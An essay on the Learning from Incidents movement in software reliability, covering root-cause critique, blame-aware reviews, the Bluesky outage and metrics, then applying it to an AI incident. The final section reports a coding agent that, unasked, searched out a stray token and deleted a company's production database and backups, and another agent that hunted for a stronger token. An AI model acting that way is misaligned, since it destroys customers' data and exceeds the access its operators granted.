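# The Learning from Incidents Movement in Software and Its Use in Reviewing AI Incidents

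## Where the movement came from and why it rejects root cause and blame

Learning from Incidents (LFI) is a community of software practitioners who want to change how companies study their failures. They use "incident" to mean an unplanned event that disrupts or threatens a service or causes harm, and that people have to respond to. Most software companies review incidents afterwards, usually in what they call a "post-mortem". In a conventional review, people look for the root cause, the single underlying fault, and assign someone to remove it. LFI's members think this approach misrepresents how complex systems fail and misses most of what people could learn from an incident. They would rather find out how the event made sense to the people involved. People who write about failures of AI systems now make similar proposals, often without mentioning the movement.

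The movement's ideas come from resilience engineering, the study of how people and organisations keep complex systems working when something unexpected happens. David Woods, now an emeritus professor at Ohio State University, founded the field between 2000 and 2003 in response to several NASA accidents, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy he later helped to start. The field's central concept is adaptive capacity, the ability of a person or organisation to adjust when circumstances change. One example is knowing which colleague to wake during an overnight outage, which a diagram of the software would not show.

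Safety-II is the related idea of studying how work usually succeeds as well as how it fails. Laura Maguire, a researcher who came to software from industrial safety, described the dispute behind it (without using the name) in o11ycast's *Ep. #59, Learning From Incidents with Laura Maguire of Jeli*. One camp in safety science wants to prevent accidents by preventing human mistakes. The other expects surprises whatever anyone does, and wants to support the people who have to cope with them. LFI belongs to the second camp. To illustrate Safety-II, Allspaw and Alexander (2026) wrote in *Learning in SRE* that when a service works 99.95% of the time, engineers focus on the missing 0.05%, a little over four hours a year, and seldom ask what keeps the service working the rest of the time.

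### From a blog post to a foundation

Many software engineers learned of the argument against root cause from John Allspaw, who published *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* on his blog, Kitchen Soap, in February 2012. Engineers already knew him for a 2009 talk with Paul Hammond on how the photo site Flickr released new code ten times a day. Allspaw worked at the online marketplace Etsy, where he became chief technology officer, and while there he took a master's degree in human factors and systems safety at Lund University in Sweden. IT Revolution reports that his advisers included the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, Woods, and Richard Cook, a physician who had written an influential paper on how complex systems fail.

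Etsy published a guide to leading blameless post-mortems in 2016. Nora Jones judged in a December 2021 post, *“Incident” shouldn’t be a four-letter word*, that it had become the standard reference for technology companies. Woods, meanwhile, had started the SNAFUcatchers, which INCOSE's *David Woods* describes as a partnership between software companies and universities. Two of the movement's favourite ideas come from the group's 2017 workshop report, known as STELLA. Cook drew a line with the software below and the people above, and pointed out that nobody touches the software directly, since engineers see it only through screens and commands. Woods added that as a system grows more complex, any one person's mental model of it quickly loses accuracy.

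Allspaw recalled in a keynote that Woods and Cook called him after he left Etsy, and the three founded Adaptive Capacity Labs. The company published the keynote as *What Progress In Learning From Incidents Actually Looks Like* (2025). Cook died in August 2022.

Jones, a reliability engineer who had worked at Netflix and Slack, gave the community its name and its public home. By Maguire's account, it began as a Slack group around Lund graduates. Jones wrote in 2021 that members had been meeting for about three years, which would put the start in 2018. Chronosphere's *Conference recap learning from incidents LFI 2023* (2023) gives 2019, the year the group went public. The newsletter SRE Weekly covered Jones's introductory post at the start of that December, along with a new article every day for the first week. Jones has said "I founded" the community, and USENIX's *Nora Jones* also calls her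 the founder, but Heavybit's *Nora Jones* calls her a co-founder.

Jones also started Jeli, which sold software for analysing incidents and released a free manual for incident reviews, the Howie guide, in December 2021. PagerDuty, whose products alert engineers on call, bought Jeli in 2023. Soon afterwards, The Unplanned Show's *Learning from incidents with Nora Jones* introduced her as the founder of a newly acquired firm. The community held its first conference in Denver on 15 and 16 February 2023, before the acquisition. Great Circle's *See you at the Learning From Incidents Conference in Denver, Feb 15-16?* (2023) called the conference the group's first "formal" event and put its capacity at 250.

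In 2026 the events are held under a different name, the Resilience in Software Foundation. Colette Alexander of the foundation led the March 2026 session on the 99.95% with Allspaw, and home.social's *resilience engineering* feed included the foundation's notice of an April workshop on a method of accident analysis. The foundation's people and subject overlap heavily with LFI's, but that doesn't make it the community's formal successor, and its activity doesn't prove that the older group still meets under its own name.

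### Why one cause is never enough

Allspaw took his title from resilience engineering. Researchers in that field attribute accidents in complex systems to several contributing factors, each necessary but only jointly sufficient.

Suppose an outage happens only when four conditions, A, B, C and D, hold at once. An investigator finds A, sees that the outage would not have happened without it, and records A as the root cause. But the same is true of B, C and D, so this test can't single out any one of them as the root. The investigator must have had some other reason for choosing A, often that the investigation stopped there.

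Allspaw suggested several reasons why people stop looking for causes. Managers want an answer quickly, and sometimes a person to punish. Engineers find failure uncomfortable and want the meeting over. Some failures are also too complicated to hold in one's head, and hindsight bias then makes the one thing somebody "should have" noticed look like the whole explanation, because people who know an outcome see it as more foreseeable than it was. The Five Whys, a popular technique from Toyota, adds to the problem because the investigator asks why the failure happened, then why that happened, and so on, with room for only one answer to each question. Allspaw thought the technique could start people thinking but would miss causes that act only in combination.

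His readers tested the argument on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. One of them listed the sequence: the captain on a break, confusing weather, frozen speed sensors, an autopilot that disconnected as designed, and pilots who held the nose up in a stall. Another replied that the last step was the root cause, because a pilot with enough altitude can recover from a stall by putting the nose down. Allspaw answered that the pilots climbed for a reason. To prevent another such crash, investigators need to know why climbing made sense to the pilots, and they won't learn that if they stop at "they should have dived."

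In a 2023 talk, *How Do We Talk to Each Other?*, Jones showed what a review can miss when it stops early. She compared two reviews of one partly fictionalised incident, in which an online shop's search page worked badly for 20 minutes. For the first, an engineer from the team involved filled in a form, recording a lack of automated checks in the code and a broken alert. For the second, an outsider looked further back and found that false alarms had been waking the search team at night in late November, and that on 3 December the team had changed the system to silence them. By Chronosphere's count, the second review's account began three weeks earlier and included eight contributing factors, compared with two in the first. Finding more factors does not make a review better, and Jones was selling a product for reviews of the second kind. Still, a company would respond differently to "the alert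 was broken" than to "exhausted people had been turning alerts off".

### Bluesky, April 2026

On Monday 6 April 2026, the social network Bluesky went down on and off for about eight hours for roughly half its users. That Friday, Bluesky engineer Jim Calabro (2026) published a frank account, *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem*. Under the heading "The Root Cause", he pointed to one missing line of code.

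The line would have capped how many lookups a single request could run at once. When some part of Bluesky needs posts, it sends a request to a program called the data plane, which looks first in memcached, a fast in-memory store, and goes to the main database only if the post is not there. This was the only kind of request to the data plane without a cap, which did no harm for a long while because a typical request was for between 1 and 50 posts. Then, the week before the outage, Bluesky deployed a new internal service. It sent fewer than three requests a second, but some of them were for 15,000 to 20,000 posts. The data plane tried to look them all up at once, opening connection after connection to memcached.

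Each connection needs a port, a number that the operating system temporarily assigns to the program making the call, and the supply of ports is finite. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer and one of LFI's early writers, worked through the consequences in *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up* on his blog, Surfing Complexity. For illustration, he used 28,232 ports, the default on his own test system, and a burst of 15,000 lookups. The limit of 1,000 idle connections that the data plane keeps open for reuse comes from Bluesky.

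- Before the burst, the idle connections occupy 1,000 ports, which leaves 27,232 free.
- The burst reuses those 1,000 connections and opens 14,000 more, which leaves 13,232 free.
- Afterwards 1,000 connections return to the idle pool and the program closes the other 14,000. Linux keeps their ports locked for about a minute, so that stray data from an old connection cannot turn up in a new one.
- A second burst within that minute needs another 14,000 ports. It finds 13,232, and 768 lookups fail.

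The service ran in this degraded state over the weekend. Its logging also contributed to Monday's collapse. The data plane logged every memcached error, and since it was making a couple of million memcached requests a second, it was soon attempting to write millions of log lines a second. Each write held up a thread (a strand of the program's work), so the system started new ones, until there were about 1,500 instead of the normal 150. The threads used up memory, and the program stalled while it tried to reclaim some, then crashed. When it restarted, connections from before the crash still had the ports locked, which produced more errors and more logging. Hochstein could not tell from Calabro's account why the system failed on Monday in particular, and suggested that traffic might simply have grown.

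| Condition | Why it did little harm by itself |
|---|---|
| Requests for 15,000–20,000 posts | With a cap, the data plane would have worked through them a few at a time |
| No cap on this kind of request | Requests normally asked for 1–50 posts |
| At most 1,000 idle connections kept for reuse | Ordinary traffic did not open thousands of connections at once |
| A log line for every memcached error | Errors were normally rare |
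| Tight memory settings | The program normally ran about 150 threads |

Other conditions made the fault hard to find. Bluesky did not measure traffic separately for each internal client, so a service sending three requests a second was nearly invisible. Errors appeared in every kind of cache at once. Calabro also saw unrelated data loss on the route from a cloud provider, which led the company to wrongly blame a third party on its status page.

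The order of events fits poorly with the idea of a root cause, because Calabro's team stabilised the service on Monday but did not find the missing cap until Wednesday. They ended the outage by improvising. They made the data plane pick a random local address for each connection, which allowed far more connections because the limit applies to each pairing of address and port. Calabro called the fix "insane". Hochstein thought it was exactly the kind of work that gets systems running again, and resilience engineering would call it adaptive capacity in use. A review that focused on the missing cap would have little reason to mention it.

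### But somebody has to fix something

An engineer may object that some conditions in the table are easier to change than others. Adding the cap takes one line, while nobody is going to redesign the internet's connection rules or stop launching new services. A team with one free afternoon needs to know which condition to fix, and people ordinarily call that condition the "root cause". One of Allspaw's readers kept hearing at work that if the team had done one particular thing, the incident would not have happened, so that was the root cause.

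The same reader rightly replied that a single action that would have prevented a disaster is not the same as a single cause of it. Choosing a repair is a decision about the future, and it depends on the cost, how much protection the repair gives, and who has the authority to decide. Engineers should make that choice openly. If they present it as a discovery about the past, the other conditions look like background and nobody looks at them again. A slide deck on Speaker Deck that sends readers to the LFI website summarizes the point as "Learning is not the same as fixing". At Bluesky, the cap stops this particular flood of connections, but it doesn't change the logging, and any other fault that made memcached fail on a large scale could start the same spiral.

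I would not be the first reader to notice that Calabro saw this too.

He used the phrase "root cause" throughout and still recommended measuring each client separately and logging less. The term therefore need not end an inquiry, and LFI's members overstate their case when they suggest that it must. The dispute is also partly about words. Bill Wilson, another of Allspaw's readers, trained in the nuclear industry in about 1994, and his instructors told him to expect two or three root causes and to look for contributing factors as well. Even a longer list of causes has to stop somewhere. The outage also required electricity, for example, but no review would mention that. A narrower claim is sound: reviewers always select which causes to include, and they do better when they know they are selecting and can give their reasons.

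### Blameless and blame-aware

Investigators most like to end their search for a cause at a person. Allspaw complained of the habit of finding the one spot where a human touched something and writing "human error" beside it. The objection to root cause therefore also applies to blame, which names a person instead of a line of code. Blame does further damage because people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet about what they did and saw.

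Jones describes a company that had built its own tool for switching features on and off, and later replaced it. The team in charge emailed all the engineers to tell them to stop using the old version. After a month-long freeze on new releases, a developer made a mistake and tried to undo it in the old tool by typing in an enormous number, as people there usually did. The number was larger than the software could read, and everything went down. When Jones asked what had happened, it turned out that the developer had not known a new tool existed, and the team had not known the old one was still running. Most of the long-serving engineers had not known about the new tool either, though the newer ones all had. Disciplining the developer for not reading the email would have left many other experienced engineers who could have made the same mistake.

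The usual remedy for blame is a blameless review, in which people can describe what they did without fear of punishment. Jones's circle came to think that many companies had misread this as a ban on names. Under such a ban, a report says only that "an engineer" changed a setting, so the reader cannot tell who knew what, or whom the responders called for help and why. Jones prefers the term "blame-aware" and credits J. Paul Reed, another member of the circle, with the idea that it is safe to name names in a truly blame-aware organisation. Software at Scale's *Incident Management with Nora Jones* (2023) also contrasts the blame-aware approach with a blameless one that tries to eliminate blame. People blame each other and themselves, and a blame-aware reviewer openly admits this and works past it.

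Naming people in a review is safe only where managers do not use the names when deciding promotions or dismissals, and a reviewer cannot guarantee that by choosing a better word. The community seems to know this. At the Denver conference, speakers who told stories of their own incidents did so unrecorded and under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not who said it.

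## How to run an investigation and tell whether it taught anything

Jeli's Howie guide gives reviewers a way to investigate an incident without searching for a single root cause. Its name is short for "how we got here", the title Hochstein and Jones used for incident write-ups when they worked together at Netflix. In Surfing Complexity's *The Howie Guide*, Hochstein welcomed it because the industry's only earlier practical manual, Etsy's, covered only the group meeting. In *Howie*, Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda describe eight stages: assign, identify, analyse, interview, calibrate, meet, report and distribute. They treat the stages as a toolbox, so a team can skip some.

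### Before the meeting

The company first assigns the investigation to one person, who stays responsible for it until the findings go out. That person needs a basic knowledge of the system and enough time to read the whole record. Maguire and colleagues would rule out anyone who took part in the response, because responders may be biased without knowing it and their colleagues may not see them as neutral. They would also rule out anyone with authority over the interviewees, since engineers find it hard to tell a boss that they were unsure or made a mistake. If interviewees spend their time defending themselves, the company may have picked the wrong investigator. A small start-up may have nobody eligible, and Maguire and colleagues suggest reminding such a team to take an outsider's view, which is much weaker protection.

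The investigator then identifies the relevant chat logs, alerts, on-call schedules, and facts about the people involved, such as how long each has worked at the organization and with whom. The investigator also decides how far to look beyond the channel where the responders coordinated. Other teams often discuss an incident in their own channels, so an investigator who looks at only one has probably missed part of what happened.

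Analysis starts with tagging, which means reading the chat log and labelling the messages that matter. Some teams use three or four labels, such as "detection" and "repair completed". Others also mark each moment when someone proposed a hypothesis or ruled one out. The level of detail usually depends on the time available. For a quick start, Maguire and colleagues suggest two labels: "narrative" for anything that helps tell the story, and "participant follow-up" for anything that raises a question. If an engineer wrote during an outage that a certain program was probably involved and that undoing its latest changes should help, the investigator would give the message both labels and add a note to ask what the engineer had noticed.

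The investigator uses the tagged messages to build one or more timelines showing how the event looked to different people. A timeline that runs straight from detection to diagnosis to repair is a bad sign, because real responses include false starts. An honest account of Bluesky's outage, for example, would include the company's mistaken suspicion of a third party.

Chat logs leave out phone calls, private messages and what people were thinking, so the next stage is interviews. The investigator can seldom talk to everyone involved. Maguire and colleagues recommend interviewing the leading responders, people who might feel blamed, people who joined in without being on call, and newcomers, who notice assumptions that others have stopped seeing. They advise calling the interview a "chat", offering a way to decline, and keeping it between 20 and 60 minutes. The interviewee should talk about five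 times as much as the interviewer, because an interviewer who does most of the talking is probably showing off knowledge instead of collecting it.

The best questions help a person recall what they saw and believed before anyone knew the outcome. Etsy's *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) gives examples for group meetings, and these work equally well in private.

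| What the participant mentions | What to ask next | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Something seemed wrong | What were you seeing or hearing at the time? | The cue |
| A decision to wake a colleague | Have you ever decided against it in a similar situation? | The options the person weighed |
| How a machine usually behaves | What normally happens just before and just after? | The person's picture of normal work |
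| A call to the database team | How did you know that was the right team? | Knowledge that nobody has written down |

Allspaw and colleagues tell facilitators to ask "how" instead of "why". In their experience, "why" prompts defensive explanations or evidence for a story the questioner already has in mind, while "how" prompts descriptions. This is a useful habit but not a strict rule, and the Howie guide includes a sample question asking an engineer why they suggested undoing a change.

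If an expert misdiagnosed the problem, it helps to ask, as Hochstein would, how they reached the wrong conclusion about the system's state, rather than how to avoid the same misdiagnosis in future, as most reviewers would. The expert's reasoning usually works, so colleagues who hear it learn how a skilled person diagnoses faults. Psychologists use optical illusions in a similar way, to learn how normal vision works.

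Before the group meets, the investigator checks the findings with participants by sending them a draft called the calibration document. It lists the data and interviews so far and the themes that have emerged. People tend to skim such drafts, so the investigator has to send specific questions with it, such as whether a particular technical detail is correct. This stage has failed if what the investigator says about participants at the meeting surprises them.

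### The meeting and the repairs

At the meeting, the participants tell the story themselves, with the investigator prompting them. Anyone interested may attend. Maguire and colleagues limit the discussion to between two and five themes, even if the calibration document contains more, and suggest letting participants choose them. They don't give a reason for those numbers, but limited meeting time is one. Allspaw and colleagues spend 35 to 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting on the timeline, which would leave four or five minutes for each of five themes.

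One of the Howie guide's authors once asked an engineer at such a meeting how they had spotted the source of a problem. The engineer had dealt with it so often that they had built a private dashboard to watch for it. Other engineers then began naming parts of the system that they distrusted and quietly monitored. A meeting won't produce much information like this if the facilitator talks more than the participants or if the discussion turns to repairs too early.

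Conventional reviews end with action items, the repairs or changes that the team assigns to someone. Allspaw and colleagues put these off because people suggest repairs before they have heard the whole story, and the rest of it often makes the suggestions pointless. A painful incident also makes people want to do something, and the quickest option is often to add another graph to a dashboard, which makes the graphs that matter harder to notice. At Etsy, the group collected ideas without judging them. After about two working days, which Allspaw calls "soak time", a few people who knew the systems met to decide which ideas were worth doing.

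Maguire and colleagues agree in principle that repairs should be discussed in a separate meeting, but they have found that many companies struggle to hold even one. They would accept discussing repairs at the end of a single meeting, provided the facilitator writes down any earlier suggestions and moves on. They also say that research supports the separation, but they cite none. The case for it rests mainly on practitioners' experience, and it doesn't justify leaving a known hazard in place for two days.

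### The report, and who should write it

The final report combines the calibration document with what came out of the meeting. It should explain the technology and its history, how people coordinated, and how events looked from several points of view. A company that puts more effort into its meetings can instead write a short overview and link to a recording. If the report only lists facts from one point of view, the earlier stages were wasted.

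The last stage is distribution, which involves choosing readers outside the team, such as customer support staff or new engineers who need to learn the system. Maguire and colleagues recommend tracking who opens the report and when. If nobody does, the company has learned little from the report.

A language model can write an incident report in seconds. Hochstein (2026), in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, objects that this removes the step where people find out whether they understand the incident. Someone explaining an outage in writing notices where the explanation and the evidence disagree. A model can describe a connection between two systems that doesn't exist, or miss one that mattered, and still write a report that sounds right to a reader who doesn't know the details. People who use a model to save effort are unlikely to check its report carefully.

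Hochstein considers this riskier than using AI to write code or diagnose an outage. Engineers can test code and see whether a diagnosis helps end the outage, but they have no such test for a report. Companies that sell these tools know about part of the problem. In *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety*, an account of building software to draft post-mortems, Datadog acknowledges that polished text can contain false information.

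Hochstein doesn't object to using models to gather the data for a report, which is tedious work. The weakest part of the objection is the claim that models won't talk to the people involved, because a company could easily have a model send them questions. The point about understanding would still hold, because even a perfectly accurate report would not give its nominal author practice in working out what happened. But many human authors also skip that practice if they are only filling in a template.

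### Choosing incidents when time is short

No company can do all this for every incident. Most choose by severity and give the most study to the outages that hurt the most customers. But a damaging incident can have a dull explanation. In a Surfing Complexity post called "Another way to rate incidents", Hochstein proposed a separate rating for learning potential. He admitted this is paradoxical, because somebody has to guess what people will learn from an investigation before anyone has done it.

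The Howie guide's appendices, which PagerDuty's *Appendices* reproduces, offer some help in guessing which incidents are worth investigating. Promising signs include the involvement of more than two teams, a new service, confusion among the responders, an apparent repeat, and a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The guide also recommends incidents that look too simple to be interesting, such as an expired security certificate. An expired certificate broke the software-building tool Bazel on Boxing Day 2025. Google's Bazel team had automated the renewal of its certificates, but adding some new subdomains had stopped the renewals, and no warning went out. Because the automation normally did the work, the people who had to make the repair were very unfamiliar with certificates and had to read the documentation during the outage. A report that gave only the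 expired certificate as the cause would not have warned other teams that automation can leave people unprepared to make repairs.

Companies can only choose among the incidents they record. Deuschl (2025), in *The Un-Incident*, estimated from years of experience that 30% to 60% of potential incidents often never enter formal tracking. That is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that near misses in particular will go unrecorded.

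For a lesser incident, the investigator can read the chat log once and skip the individual interviews. Maguire and colleagues still recommend that the investigator identify the key participants and either call on them at the meeting or ask them to check the draft, so that they can correct the story.

### Signs of learning

Etsy's facilitators considered a meeting successful if at least one person learned something that would affect their future work and at least half of those present said they would attend another. Both tests are easy to pass and rely on self-reports.

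Allspaw (2020) preferred to judge learning by what people do. His talk, *Findings From The Field*, drew on two years of observing how companies handle incidents, including both clients of Adaptive Capacity Labs and other companies. Engineers mostly treated reviews as a chore, wrote reports to reassure their managers, and did not read other teams' reports. They learned from incidents in informal conversations that nobody recorded. Allspaw challenged managers to spend one quarter counting, without announcing it, how many people from outside the affected teams chose to read reports or attend reviews. He also suggested checking whether code comments link to reports and whether reports are used to train new staff.

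Allspaw did not say how many companies he had observed or how he had selected them, and he runs a business that helps companies with the failings he described, so his findings are best treated as an experienced consultant's impressions. The measures he proposed are also limited, because although people must read a report to learn from it, as he pointed out, they may read it and learn nothing.

Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, studied what happens to a lesson after someone writes it down. They analysed 13 public incident reports, from companies including GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven people with experience of learning from failures. The reports contained 50 explicit lessons. They listed at least one planned action for 29 of the lessons and none for the other 21. Actions for some of those 21 may have been in other documents, and some lessons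 may have been meant only to guide later decisions.

The interviewees gave reasons why lessons get lost. Planned work competes with other projects. Many lessons are too specific to help another team. One engineer had no time to read all the company's reports and thought perhaps one every two or three weeks was worth reading. Another interviewee had seen changes prompted by reviews cause new incidents, which supports Etsy's caution about hurried repairs.

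Sillito and Pope also describe a team that in 2018 drew the lesson "configuration is code" from an outage that had affected millions of users. Over lunch its engineers designed a tool to put the lesson into practice across the company, and one of them sent the design to management. Five years later nobody had started to build it. By Etsy's test the team had probably learned something. Sillito and Pope draw on theories of organisational learning, which count something as learned only if the organisation changes how it works, and by that standard the team had not learned. LFI's members are right that a review can be valuable without producing a repair, but a company that never changes anything gains little from its reviews. The study is small and preliminary, relies on reports that companies chose to publish, and did not measure whether later outages became rarer or shorter.

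### Why average repair time is a poor measure

Managers often look for that evidence in the mean time to repair (MTTR), the average time from the start of an incident to its end. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes. Most incidents are short, but a few are extremely long and can distort the average. Courtney Nash ran the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of reports on software failures. Her *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) describes a company whose figures for one quarter looked terrible because a minor update to its logs had stayed open for 116 hours. If nine other incidents had lasted an hour each, the average would have been 12.5 hours. Shortening those nine by 10% would have lowered it by about five minutes.

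Štěpán Davidovič, a reliability engineer at Google, tested the measure in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021) using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random process many times to see how often each result occurs. By Nash's account, he took real incidents from Google and several other companies, split them into two groups, and shortened every incident in one group, as if the company had bought a product that worked. He then compared the two averages. Nash's team repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the group with the shortened incidents had the longer average.

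A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the standard deviation of repair times, a measure of their spread, is twice their average, which would not be unusual for data this uneven. A company makes every incident 10% shorter and compares 100 incidents from before the change with 100 from after it. As a fraction of the old average, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

√((2² + 1.8²) / 100) ≈ 0.27

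Chance alone therefore moves the comparison by about 27%, enough to hide a 10% improvement. Even with that improvement, the average would appear to get worse about 35% of the time. For the average to fall 95% of the time, the company would need roughly 2,000 incidents on each side of the comparison. Of the three companies whose figures Nash reproduced from Davidovič's report, the busiest had 609 incidents in 2019.

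In the VOID incident database, Nash found no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. The analysis covered the 7,000 or so incidents with the necessary data, out of almost 10,000 collected by late 2022. ITOps Times reported that the database opened in 2021 with 1,803 reports from 598 organisations. By late 2022 it covered only 613 organisations, so the added reports came mostly from companies already in it. The data are rough because companies decide for themselves when an incident starts and how severe it is, but they don't support the assumption that a shorter incident did less harm.

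Counting incidents works no better. Great Circle argues in *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) that a rising count can be a sign of success, because a growing company has more users, features and engineers. de Vesine and Luck warn in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that both measures create perverse incentives. For example, a team can lower its average repair time by declaring more trivial incidents. GitLab also aims to contain more than 80% of its serious incidents within 30 minutes. Outliers distort this measure less, because an incident of 116 hours counts as a single miss, but the figure will still fluctuate at a company with few serious incidents.

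Nash would rather count the people and teams drawn into an incident, the near misses, and voluntary participation in reviews. An IBM division of 12,000 people started tracking participation in early 2022. Between 85 and 100 people attended each monthly meeting on incidents, and the reports had 300 unique views. That is a respectable audience for voluntary reading, but it is only 2.5% of the division even if each view came from a different person.

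### Does any of this reduce outages?

No controlled comparison shows that companies that investigate incidents this way have fewer or shorter outages. Allspaw, Nash, and Sillito and Pope did not attempt one. Nash said in 2022 that companies using the approach would have a competitive and performance advantage, but called this a "pretty deep suspicion".

Several of the leading advocates also sell consulting or software, including Adaptive Capacity Labs and Jeli. PagerDuty, which bought Jeli, now publishes the Howie guide. Verica, which published the 2022 VOID report, was also a reliability company, and its announcement of the report quoted Jeli as saying it was excited to support the research. These commercial interests don't undermine the case against average repair time, which Davidovič made while at Google and which anyone with a list of incidents can check. They are a bigger problem for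 the claim that deeper reviews are worth the effort, because it rests largely on the testimony of people who profit from it.

In Surfing Complexity's *Reliability as a game of improving the odds* (2026), Hochstein argues that no reliability work could meet a demand for proof that it works. Engineers often justify a project by estimating that it would have prevented, say, 20% of past serious incidents, but Hochstein has never seen anyone go back to check such an estimate. Incidents vary so much, and systems change so often, that any honest figure would have margins of error too wide to be useful. He thinks of reliability work as improving the odds. The next incident will be different, but responders will mostly have the same tools, and those who have studied how colleagues used them should do better. He is confident that this benefit exists, though he says he cannot quantify it.

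He is probably right that one company's outage record can't settle the matter. But the benefit he describes is a gain in skill, which is easier to test than reliability. A company could give the same practice outage to engineers who had attended these reviews and engineers who had not, and see which group diagnosed it better.

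## Reviewing an incident that involves an AI system

AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, are now involved in incidents alongside people. The deletion of a company's live database in April 2026 shows how far LFI's methods apply when an AI agent is involved.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting firm, Railway. The agent searched for a token (a password for software), found one in an unrelated file,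 and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the production data, the live records that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Crane could see.

### Dates, outage and recovery

Published accounts disagree on basic facts. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the same date for the deletion.

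The often-repeated figure of 30 hours is the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is marked as AI-generated, describes it as a "30-hour outage". The outage was shorter than that, because by the time Crane posted, he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The gaps lasted about two days.

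*AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) described three months of data as permanently lost, but Railway recovered it. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) called the recovery "apparently" complete, and Railway says the customer has all its data.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Another Railway customer deletes production data with the same command |
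| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes PocketOS's volume; Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental customers arrive to collect cars that PocketOS has no record of; Crane rebuilds bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway restores the data |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its account |

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. So the repair itself took up little of the two days. Crane quoted a reply from Cooper on X that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but complained in the same post that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible.

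Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. An LFI reviewer would ask Railway's staff what they saw that weekend, whom they asked, and who knew about the off-site copies. Their answers could help the next customer more than any finding about the agent.

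### The contributing factors

At least five conditions combined to produce the loss:

- The credentials in the staging environment did not match, which gave the agent a problem to solve.
- A token with wide powers lay in a file that the agent could read. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data.
- Railway's programming interface (API) carried out deletions at once, with no confirmation and no way to undo them.
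- Deleting a volume also removed the customer's ordinary backups of it.
- The agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, instead of stopping to ask.

The fourth condition did not help cause the deletion, but without it PocketOS could have repaired the mistake in an hour or so. Instead, the repair took a weekend of manual work.

Crane and Railway disagree about the second. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, the narrowest of which limits a token to one environment of one project, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Apart from a scheme for third-party apps, the levels restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the web addresses of a live service might still have been able to delete the live data.

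The third condition had already caused harm in a case where no agent was reported to be involved. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) told Railway's support forum that they had meant to delete one of two conflicting volumes through the API but had picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard, not the API. The reply did not mention off-site copies, and the forum later marked the thread as solved because nobody had added to it. Railway changed the API only after the PocketOS incident. A reviewer would ask whether anyone treated the earlier report as a warning about the design, or only as one customer's bad luck.

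### Who gets the blame

Crane's title blames the agent, which it says "confessed in writing", but his text calls the event a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design. He points out that Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Cooper blamed both the agent and the customer, telling Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been given a token with full permissions.

Many readers blamed PocketOS. *Bad Vibes* (2026), a hostile line-by-line reply to Crane's post, accused him of shifting the blame. One reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run the deletion command. According to Crane, nobody made that choice, because nobody at PocketOS knew the token allowed it.

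Hochstein thinks that blaming an incident on carelessness stops other companies from learning from it. He calls this distancing through differencing, a term from a 2006 chapter by Cook and Woods for dismissing another group's incident because that group seems different from one's own. Their example is a chemical fire at an American factory. The staff knew that the company had already had a similar fire at a plant overseas, but they had decided it could not happen to them because they thought the foreign workers were less skilled and less careful. After their own fire, workers in the same part of the plant blamed it on the other shift being less skilled.

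An engineer who concludes that PocketOS used AI irresponsibly, and that "we" are more responsible, is reasoning the same way. Hochstein adds that it makes little sense to say people "should have known" something. Someone can be at fault for knowingly taking an excessive risk, but PocketOS did not know it was taking this one.

That last point goes a little too far, since people can sometimes be blamed for not checking. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a company holding other firms' bookings has good reason to keep a recent copy elsewhere. But another company can learn that lesson without deciding how careless Crane was. This particular accident also could not happen at a company whose agents run where no production credentials exist. To find out whether that describes its own setup, a company needs to search the agents' machines for forgotten tokens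 rather than assume that its staff are more careful.

O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database* comes closest to LFI's view, treating AI as an amplifier of ordinary weaknesses such as broad credentials that never expire. A person making the same mistakes would have worked more slowly and might have noticed partway through. This account fits the evidence best, though it can make the agent's part look smaller than it was. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April had meant to delete one, whereas the agent had not been told to delete any and searched for a credential that nobody had given it. The article notes that a narrower token would not have been a complete fix for that reason, and mentions a client whose agent had also searched for a more powerful token and found one.

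### What Railway changed

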